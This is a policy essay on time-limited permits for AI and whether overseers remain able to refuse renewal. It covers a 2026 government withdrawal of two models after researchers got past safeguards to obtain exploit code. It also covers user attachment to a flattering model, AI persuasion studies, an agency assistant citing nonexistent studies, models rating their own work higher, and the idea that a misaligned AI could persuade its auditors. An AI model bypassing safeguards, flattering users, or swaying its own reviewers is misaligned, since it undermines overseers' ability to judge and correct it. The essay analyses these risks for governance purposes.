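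A decommissioning fund pays to dismantle a power plant, while customers pay separately for replacement electricity. With AI, dismantling would be cheap, since a developer can delete a model in minutes. Most of the cost would fall on users who have to rehire and retrain people. A legislature could charge for each year's use of the technology and have an independent trustee hold the money for these users. If 200 hospitals would each need $3 million to return to other methods (illustrative figures), the fund would need $600 million. Each hospital would pay $600,000 a year over a five-year term. The charge might also slow adoption, which would help limit shutdown costs.

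Owners may also want compensation. Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants in 2010 and reversed the decision a few months later, after the Fukushima accident. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the state owed some utilities compensation, partly for money they had spent relying on the extension. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. Owners have a much weaker claim if their permit states from the start when it ends and that nobody will be paid if it isn't renewed.

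### The right to a hearing

In the United States, the government may not take away property without due process of law, and courts often treat a licence that someone needs to earn a living as property. *Bell v. Burson* (1971) concerned a Georgia clergyman who drove between rural communities for his work. After a child cycled into his car, the state moved to suspend his driving licence because he had no insurance. The Supreme Court held that Georgia first had to give him a hearing on whether he could be liable for the accident.

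The amount of process the government owes varies. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the government's interests. In an emergency, the government can often act first and hold a prompt hearing afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act also normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before revoking the licence. The agency can skip this step if the holder broke the rules wilfully or if public health or safety requires it.

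Letting a permission expire can avoid much of this. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university had declined to rehire an assistant professor after a one-year contract. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because nothing in the contract entitled him to another year. On the same day, in *Perry v. Sindermann*, the Court let a Texas teacher try to prove that his college had an unwritten tenure system, even though he also had one-year contracts.

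These were employment cases, and a court might treat an AI permit differently. But they suggest that a regulator that renews every permit without question could eventually give developers a right to a hearing when it wants to refuse renewal. The law should therefore state explicitly that no permit holder is entitled to renewal, and the regulator has to act accordingly.

### Substitutes and people who can use them

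Even a well-funded shutdown fails if nobody remembers how to do the work without the technology. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in 1998, because satellites had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy could disable GPS. A licensing requirement can preserve a rarely used skill for decades. The US Merchant Marine Academy taught navigation by the stars throughout, because its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing exam.

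Medicine offers some early evidence that skills may fade quickly. In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres started using an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. They were part of a trial in which the examination date determined whether the doctor used AI, so doctors still did many examinations without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted examinations with those from before the system arrived, and published the results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

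In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the three months after, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4 percent. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and the link between AI and the lower rate remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

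This doesn't prove that AI weakened the doctors' skills, because other things may have changed at the same time. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in the second period, less than they had found without it in the first. That makes explanations such as workload or a different mix of patients more plausible. The study also covered only one country and three months of AI use, and it can't show whether the doctors would have recovered with practice. Still, a fall in detection of this size would matter, and it appeared in experienced doctors who were still working without AI about half the time.

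A legislature that permits the intensive-care system could require every hospital to staff some shifts without it. The hospitals would lose some of the system's benefit on those shifts, and some patients might die as a result if the system really is better than the staff. Such a serious loss would be hard to justify for a technology that nobody expects to withdraw. Where withdrawal is a real possibility, the hospitals could reduce the loss by having staff do part of their practice on simulators. They would also need to keep the older monitors and the contracts to maintain them.

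### When stopping is dangerous

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so somebody has to keep replacing them. Meanwhile, carbon dioxide can keep building up. If the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming that the particles had prevented would happen quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

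Andy Jones and colleagues (2013) compared how 11 climate models simulated a sudden end to solar geoengineering. In each simulation, reduced sunlight offset the effect of steadily rising carbon dioxide for 50 years and then returned to normal at once. All the models showed rapid warming afterwards. Plants, animals and farmers would have far less time to adapt than if the same warming had come gradually.

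Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people overstate the danger. Countries would have several months to restart the spraying before much of the cooling disappeared, and they could keep spare aircraft in different places. They could also end a programme safely by phasing it out over decades. This argument is persuasive about accidents, but less so about politics. If a sunset clause ended all spraying at once, an ordinary legislative deadlock would be enough to cause the shock.

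Suppose geoengineering offsets 1°C of warming, and legislators decide that ending it should add no more than 0.25°C per decade (illustrative figures). Winding it down would take 40 years. The earlier rule for the longest safe term subtracts the wind-down time, so no ordinary term would be short enough. A programme offsetting only 0.1°C could end in four years at the same pace. A legislature could allow a small programme and require a new permission before anyone enlarged it. If the permission lapsed, the law should require the operator to reduce the spraying on a fixed schedule.

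An AI system that balances a power grid would need a much shorter wind-down, but the same principle applies. The operators should hand control back to people one region at a time, outside peak hours, and shut off the safety functions last.

### How the United States withdrew two AI models in June 2026

A shutdown of advanced AI took place in June 2026 and is one reason Conner calls the administration's review process a de facto licensing system.

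Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few organisations working on cyber defence could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

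*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the findings minor. It later tested several weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that every one could write the same demonstration code.

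At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Its public notice appeared about three and a half hours after the letter, according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's cloud service also removed both models in all regions.

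Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The software company Notion had to disable Fable in its product for almost 19 days (Pulsetic, *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order covered them directly. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion was arguing its own case, and Anthropic's older models were still available, but losing a model can clearly hurt a company that has only just started using it.

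#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. It can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one as broad as this.

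Using a model may not count as an export. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover it.

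The department could reply that a foreign company can train a copy of a model by asking it huge numbers of questions, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review points to compiled software, the form that computers run. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, yet the regulations don't count giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The department also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although its order covered all foreign nationals. It had a stronger legal basis in a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, but that law still concerns exports.

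Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government wanted to block Fable for everyone and knew that an order about foreigners would have that effect. If so, it used a trade law to recall a product, without published standards or a hearing. Because Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court, the lack of standards made it hard to tell whether the order was a security measure or a punishment. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to write a law that allows temporary restrictions and requires disclosure and access to the courts.

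#### Why the shutdown was easy

On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

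The episode shows that a government can cut off worldwide access to a leading AI model in an evening. This was possible because the weights sat on servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners, and because Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong. Tech Policy Press notes that users of such a model have access to it without possessing it. The order would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights.

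The case is much weaker evidence about living without a technology. The public had been able to use Fable for only three days, and could go back to the models they had used the previous week. Nobody had closed a department or forgotten how to do a job because of it. A government that withdrew every advanced model after five years of use would find it far harder, even if users didn't fight the decision. The order was also clumsy. On paper it covered only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from Americans, so it couldn't limit the shutdown to them. A developer that could switch off access by country, use or customer would give a government better options.

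### Rehearsing a shutdown

The only reliable way to find out whether people can manage without a technology is to have them try. American reactor owners hold a full emergency exercise with state and local authorities every two years, and federal officials evaluate it. A permit for the intensive-care system could require a similar exercise. The intervals and limits below are illustrative.

| What to test | How often | What counts as failure |
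|---|---|---|
| The regulator orders the developer to cut off selected hospitals | Every six months | Access continues after one hour, or other hospitals lose the system too |
| A ward works a full shift without the system | Every three months | Staff have to turn the system back on, or urgent treatment is late |
| All hospitals in a region work without it for three days | Every year | Hospitals run short of staff or equipment, or start turning patients away |
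| Staff assess recorded cases unaided | Every year | They do worse than before the system arrived, by more than an agreed margin |
| An auditor checks the fund, spare equipment and supply contracts | Every year | The hospitals could not complete the wind-down in the six months allowed |

The regional test matters because twenty hospitals could each pass on their own while counting on the same agency nurses, then fail when they all need those nurses at once. The regulator should choose the dates and give short notice, or managers will bring in extra staff and the result will look better than it should.

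The test must not harm patients. The system could keep running in the background with its advice hidden, so that doctors can restore the advice in seconds if someone is in danger. Restoring it would count as a failed test, but nobody should be punished for it, since staff who fear blame may wait too long.

A short rehearsal can reveal delays and shortages but will miss a moderate decline in skill. A study would need about 820 patients before the system arrives and 820 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland. One ward will not see that many in three days, so the regulator has to combine results from many hospitals. It also needs to measure how well staff perform before the system arrives, because that information is very hard to recover later.

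The results have to reach legislators while they can still act. The regulator must decide on the intensive-care permit by December 2031, so the last regional rehearsal should happen by early that year. If the hospitals fail, no new hospital should get the system until they pass a repeat test that summer. If they fail again, the regulator should publish how long a safe withdrawal would take, and the hospitals should start using the fund to hire and retrain staff before the renewal vote.

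## How a technology can influence the people who renew it

Rehearsals can show whether hospitals would manage without the intensive-care system, but not whether legislators would still be willing to refuse to renew its authorization. By 2032 the developer may be one of the country's largest political donors, and many nurses may never have worked without the system. The legislators' own staff may be using a model from the same company to summarise the accident reports.

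The people who decide on renewal are the technology's overseers. They include voters, legislators, regulators, courts and experts. The worry about them is a short argument:

1. A renewal shows that a society still consents to a technology only if its overseers could have refused.
2. Some technologies make overseers less able to refuse while the permission is running.
3. When overseers renew such a technology, their vote may therefore show only how much influence it has gained.

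If this argument is right, the vote may be poor evidence of consent even if the technology is harmless and the vote was right.

### What it means to be able to refuse

John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with someone he longs to see, and is then locked in. When he wakes up, he stays willingly, although he couldn't leave. A legislature might just as willingly renew a technology that it couldn't have stopped, so consent can be real even when refusal is impossible. But an observer who knows only that the man is still in the room can't tell whether he wants to be there. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what a vote proves than about what consent is.

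The ability to refuse also comes in degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the technologies that come up for renewal are harmful, and that overseers always renew the harmless ones. If they refuse 80 percent of the harmful ones, only about 17 percent of the technologies they renew are harmful, so a renewal is reassuring. If they refuse only 20 percent, the figure is 44 percent. If they never refuse, it is 50 percent, the same as before the vote, so the public learns nothing from a renewal about whether a technology is harmful.

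Whether technologies weaken overseers in this way is an empirical question. As the losses from a shutdown grow, refusing renewal becomes harder, but a legislature can recognise those losses and still judge the technology accurately. Political money, grateful users, persuasion and the use of the technology in the review itself are more troubling, because they could change the vote even when a shutdown would cause little loss.

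### Money at every renewal

An expiry date brings an industry back to legislators at each renewal. In Gersen's simple model, a permanent statute is worth $10 million to an industry and a five-year one about $4.1 million. If the industry pays full value for each five-year statute, its payments also total $10 million in present value. The expiry date leaves the total unchanged but lets the legislators in office at each renewal collect a share.

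Economists call it rent seeking when a group spends money to win a favour from government, and rent extraction when politicians get money by threatening to withhold one. Madison feared that rent seeking would increase as an expiry date approached. Gersen is less sure that expiry dates increase it overall. A temporary law is worth less than a permanent one, so each group has less reason to spend. But it also costs less to obtain, so smaller groups can afford to compete for it. Opponents also get another chance to lobby when a law is due to expire. The National Rifle Association's lobbying helped stop Congress from renewing the assault weapons ban in 2004.

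Lobbying can also inform legislators. Frank Fagan's thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, models how an industry that wants an extension may reveal information that helps them decide. This is an advantage if legislators can check what the industry tells them.

The simple model assumes that the benefit stays the same each year, but the benefit from a successful technology grows. If the industry's annual benefit had risen from $1 million to $10 million by the first expiry date, another five years would be worth about $41 million. The industry would have ten times as much reason to lobby as it had at the start, and would have earned the money to do so. Its opponents' income would probably not have grown as much.

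The American elections of November 2026 were an early test of how much AI money can influence who wins. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By April, it and its affiliates had announced raising more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

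A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, arguing that opponents of regulation already had vast resources.

The results were poor for the industry. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner also ran on AI safety, so the campaign against AI regulation failed too. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that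 only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

These defeats suggest that money can't easily make an unpopular technology popular, but they are weaker evidence that it can't buy a renewal. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where a donor can gain the goodwill of someone who is almost certain to vote on the next AI bill without needing to change the election result. Few voters follow such bills as closely as they follow a Senate race.

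The competition between the two networks also gave the public some protection, because each had a reason to expose the other. But that protection depended on the companies wanting different rules. If the permission to sell any advanced AI model were about to lapse, OpenAI and Anthropic would both risk losing their main business, and their donations might well support the same side.

### Users who become supporters

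In 1993 the political scientist Paul Pierson described how policies create their own supporters, a process called policy feedback. A programme gives people money or other benefits, which gives them a reason to defend those benefits and sometimes the means to do it. People also make long-term plans around the programme. It changes how they see their interests, so that people who had little in common begin to think of themselves as a group.

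For example, no organised group of federal pensioners existed when Congress created Social Security in 1935. In May 1981, when the Reagan administration proposed cutting benefits for people who retired early, the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution against the plan.

Pierson later compared Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to cut welfare. Thatcher had more success with Britain's earnings-related state pension. It had started only in 1978, so few people were drawing much from it when her government cut it back in 1986. This fits the case for setting a technology's expiry date early, when it has fewer committed users.

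Fagan's thesis describes how legislators can use this process deliberately. When they face strong opposition, they can pass a law for a short time, wait while people get used to it, and then extend it more easily. Fagan presents this as a way to make good laws easier to introduce, but it would also work for a bad law that people got used to.

Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o showed how quickly an AI system can acquire defenders. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it for most users. People protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored it as an option within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other purposes.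 One person complained that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business".

Those posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show what most users thought. If anything, that makes OpenAI's reversal more striking, because a vocal minority got the model back while most of the company's hundreds of millions of users said nothing. Legislators face the same imbalance when a few people would lose a great deal and most would barely notice.

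Some of the attachment may have come from a fault in the model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that people may fight the retirement of a model built for emotional rapport. If developers train models to please people, users will defend the ones that please them most, even if those models have no goal of surviving.

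OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. Protests continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but this time the company didn't reverse its decision. The six-month delay had let most people move to newer models. Support for a technology can therefore shrink during a term if a better alternative appears. OpenAI would have found it much harder to retire every chatbot at once.

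### Changing people's minds

An AI system can also argue with voters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes.

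The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by about 7.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI system limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

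Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

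Both studies found that an open conversation with AI can change minds. They disagree about how much this matters, because people outside an experiment can skip or leave the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. But an advertisement can reach someone who never chose to discuss politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies. This is a good reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts, although a shift of a point or two would be hard to detect in an election result.

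Small shifts can decide a close renewal. Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf reactor with 50.5 percent of the vote, so it would have opened if about 1 voter in 200 had switched sides. The fading of a persuasive effect matters less if the persuasion comes in the last week of a campaign. An eight-week study of one economic policy also doesn't settle what would happen over a five-year term, when people might ask a chatbot whether chatbots should stay legal.

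Legislators usually know more about a bill than the public does, but that may not protect them much from AI persuasion. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and still 5.4 points among the better informed.

### When reviewers use the technology themselves

Officials can also come to depend on a technology for the work of reviewing it. Legislators, regulators and judges already use AI in other decisions:

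- In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.
- In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, to help with tasks such as reviewing trial plans and summarising reports of side effects. The following month CNN reported that, according to employees, Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist.
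- In September 2025 leaders of the US House of Representatives announced that up to 6,000 staff would get access to Microsoft's Copilot.
- In October 2025 two federal judges told the Senate that their staff had used AI to draft court orders containing serious errors. Both had withdrawn the orders.
- In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations.

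These cases show that officials in all three branches of government have this habit, but none of them were deciding whether to renew permission for the AI system they were using, and none of the cases shows a developer gaining a favourable decision. Invented studies are among the easier errors to catch, because somebody can look for the study, while it is much harder to notice that a summary leaves out the most worrying accident.

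AI tools can also influence the people who write with them. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side, and they were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. A legislative aide who drafts a briefing on AI with an AI assistant could be influenced in the same way.

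Models can also favour their own work. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to rate their own news summaries above other summaries that people judged equally good. Rating summaries is very different from reviewing safety, but the finding is a reason to be careful about asking a model to assess itself or a closely related model.

The simplest danger is that the regulator's own AI tools share the weaknesses of the system under review. Suppose the intensive-care system sometimes misses early signs of infection in elderly patients, and the regulator uses a model from the same developer to sort thousands of incident reports. If that model has the same weakness, it may classify those cases as unavoidable deaths. The regulator would then renew the permit based on inaccurate summaries, even if it reviewed them carefully. Hackenburg and colleagues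 raise a worse possibility, that a misaligned AI system, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, could persuade the people auditing it.

A regulator that gave up AI tools might not be able to read everything it receives. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on a plan to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million produced by a campaign that the broadband industry funded. AI makes fake comments cheaper to write and harder to recognise.

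### Two powerful companies that lost at renewal

Very influential companies have sometimes lost privileges when their permission came up for renewal. The British East India Company had a monopoly on British trade with Asia and came to rule much of India. From 1793 Parliament renewed its charter every 20 years and took something away nearly every time. In 1813 it ended the monopoly on trade with India. In 1833 it ended the remaining monopoly on trade with China and made the company stop trading altogether. In 1853 it took away the directors' power to hand out jobs in the Indian civil service.

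The company had been influential. It had lent the government large sums, and many members of Parliament owned its shares or had worked for it. But by 1813 merchants and manufacturers in cities such as Liverpool and Glasgow wanted the Indian trade for themselves, and they sent Parliament many petitions. Napoleon had closed much of Europe to British goods, so finding new markets seemed urgent. The company was also in debt and needed the government's help.

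Parliament was much less willing to end the company's rule over India. It renewed that power in 1833 and in 1853, when it set no expiry date. It also compensated shareholders for the loss of trade in 1833 with a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent a year, paid from Indian taxes. The company lost its power to govern only in 1858, after a vast rebellion. Renewal votes worked fairly well for British merchants who wanted a share of the trade, but did very little for the Indians living under the company's rule, who had no vote.

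The Second Bank of the United States came closer to buying its renewal. Congress chartered it in 1816 for 20 years, and it held the federal government's deposits. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for a new charter in 1832, four years before the old one expired. The bank had lent money to members of Congress and newspaper editors, and it paid for pamphlets defending itself. Senator Daniel Webster, one of its leading defenders, also worked for it as a lawyer. In December 1833 he wrote to Biddle that his retainer had not been "renewed or refreshed as usual".

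The lobbying worked in Congress, where the new charter passed the Senate by 28 to 20 and the House by 107 to 85. But President Andrew Jackson vetoed it, the Senate fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him, and he won re-election that November. When Jackson then moved the government's deposits elsewhere, Biddle cut back lending, partly hoping that the distress would change minds in Congress. Many people blamed the bank instead, and its federal charter expired in 1836.

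The expiry date decided the outcome, because Jackson would have needed Congress to repeal a permanent charter, and both chambers had just voted to renew the existing one.

Both companies faced rivals who wanted their business and could take it over. Private merchants could ship goods from India, and state banks could hold the government's money. An AI developer would face similar rivals if only its own permit were expiring. If a permission covered all advanced AI, the industry would be united behind renewal, although workers who had lost jobs and neighbours of data centres might still organise against it.

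The critics of both companies could also form and spread their views without the companies' help. The bank paid some newspapers, but many others attacked it. Critics would be less independent if journalists, campaigners and the president's advisers all did their research with the technology under review. The November 2026 results suggest that critics have kept their independence so far.

Neither case shows how often influence fails, because historians write less about charters that legislators renewed without a fight. A refusal to renew may also be unwise. A banking panic followed in 1837, and historians still argue about how much Jackson's policies contributed to it.

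### When each refusal is less likely than the last

Suppose reviewers would have an 80% chance of refusing to renew a visibly harmful technology at the first renewal. The technology's influence over them then grows, so the chance of refusal at each later renewal is 70% of what it was at the one before (all figures are illustrative). If the harm becomes visible only at the third renewal, the chance of refusal will have fallen to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%.

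| Renewal | Chance of refusal | Chance the technology is still permitted afterwards | The same if the chance of refusal stayed at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 39 percent | 61 percent | 20 percent |
| Fourth | 27 percent | 44 percent | 4 percent |
| Fifth | 19 percent | 36 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Sixth | 13 percent | 31 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Tenth | 3 percent | 24 percent | Almost zero |

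If reviewers stay as alert as they were at the start, the harmful technology is almost certain to lose eventually. If their chance of refusing keeps shrinking, the technology escapes for ever with a probability of

(1 − 0.392) × (1 − 0.274) × (1 − 0.192) × … ≈ 0.22.

An endless series of votes therefore does not guarantee a refusal. The chances of refusal from the third renewal onwards add up to only about 1.3, however many votes are held, and most of that total comes from the first few. When such a sum is finite and no single refusal is certain, there is some chance that the technology will be renewed every time.

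Early evidence is very valuable under these assumptions. The technology would have about a 2 percent chance of escaping if the harm were visible from the first renewal, and a 51 percent chance if the harm appeared only at the fifth.

More frequent votes would also help if influence grows with time rather than with each vote. Suppose terms last five years, so the harm appears in year 15. Voting every two and a half years from then on would reduce the chance of permanent escape from 22 percent to about 7 percent, assuming reviewers examine the technology as carefully each time as they would every five years.

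The example also treats each vote as a separate chance. The same legislators may overlook the same problem repeatedly, so additional votes may add little. It also assumes that a refusal is final, although Canada's anti-terrorism powers came back after six years. And it assumes that the chance of refusal declines steadily, but a disaster can make refusal much more likely, and supporters can change their minds, as Democrats did about the independent counsel law. If the chance of refusal never fell below 5 percent, the technology would eventually be refused, but at that rate the average wait would be 20 renewals, or a century with five-year terms.

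### Learning or capture?

People may become less willing to refuse a technology because they have learned that it is good. Before the first birth by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, some critics feared that the technique would produce children with serious abnormalities. It has since led to millions of births and is widely accepted. Although IVF created its own supporters, including the parents and the children, anyone can check the medical evidence, so a legislature that had become less willing to ban it would have been learning from the results.

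This reply is a serious problem for the original argument. In the declining-refusal example, the technology is assumed to be harmful, so every drop in the chance of refusal is a mistake. Real overseers don't know whether a technology is harmful, and a fall in opposition looks much the same whether it is or not. Growing support alone therefore can't show that a technology has captured its overseers, meaning that they would now approve it whatever the evidence.

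To help distinguish learning from capture, researchers could give similar groups of reviewers files on the intensive-care system that are identical except that one reports twice as many deaths. If the reviewers had learned to trust the system because of its good record, many more of them should reject it when the file reports more deaths. If they approved it at about the same rate in both groups, the number of deaths had little effect on their decisions.

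It also matters who has changed their mind. If people who neither use the technology nor profit from it have become more favourable after seeing the same evidence, learning is a more likely explanation. Support only from users and shareholders is harder to interpret. Users have something to lose, but they also know things that outsiders don't. For example, a GPT-4o user who said the model had helped them through a bad year may have been right.

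Asking people whether they feel better informed is not much use, because they are not very good at telling persuasion from manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether people thought the persuader had made things up.

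Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss conspiracy theories that they were unsure about with an AI system. The AI argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and it could substantially raise or lower their belief. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards, but later corrections reversed the effect. It would therefore be useful to check whether overseers still support renewal after they hear the best available critics and have time to examine both sides' claims.

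Comparing legislators' old and new reasons can also help. If they said in 2030 that five deaths a year from the system's errors would be unacceptable, and in 2032 they accept ten, they should be able to explain why. They might have learned that the older methods caused 30 a year. If nobody can point to anything they have learned since 2030, it is more likely that the technology influenced them.

These tests work best when people disagree about facts, and are much less useful when a technology has changed what people value. Adults who grew up confiding in an AI companion might care less about privacy than their parents do, and more about never being alone. The parents could call this capture, and their children could reply that the parents' own values came from earlier technologies. A better accident record would not settle that argument, because the two sides disagree about what matters.

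## Protecting the renewal review from the technology under review

Safeguards for the renewal review belong in the law that first permits the technology. If overseers wait until 2032 to ask whether the intensive-care system has influenced them, they may already be too used to it to judge. France took this approach in its law allowing a trial of AI surveillance cameras, which set an end date, limited what the software could do and required an evaluation before the trial ended.

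### The French camera trial

In May 2023, mainly because of the 2024 Paris Olympics, the French parliament let police forces and transport operators try out AI software on live camera images from large sporting, cultural and recreational events. The software alerts a human operator when it detects one of a few listed situations, such as a person entering a closed area, a dangerously dense crowd or an abandoned bag. It may not use facial recognition. The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025, with an evaluation due three months earlier.

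The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) explains that the evaluators had little time. When they started work in early 2024, officials had already written the technical requirements and chosen the suppliers. On 25 July 2024, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony, the committee settled how it would measure results. It had an independent chairman, 13 outside members and ten members from the services involved in the trial, including Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police.

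The software did some tasks much better than others. On the cameras of RATP, which runs the Paris metro, about 80 percent of alerts about people in closed areas during the Olympics were correct, but 78 percent of those about abandoned objects were false. The national railway, SNCF, had 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Games. Of these, 168 were false, 81 were for maintenance equipment, and staff considered the other 21 useful. In Cannes, the software once flagged the pavement as a person lying on the ground.

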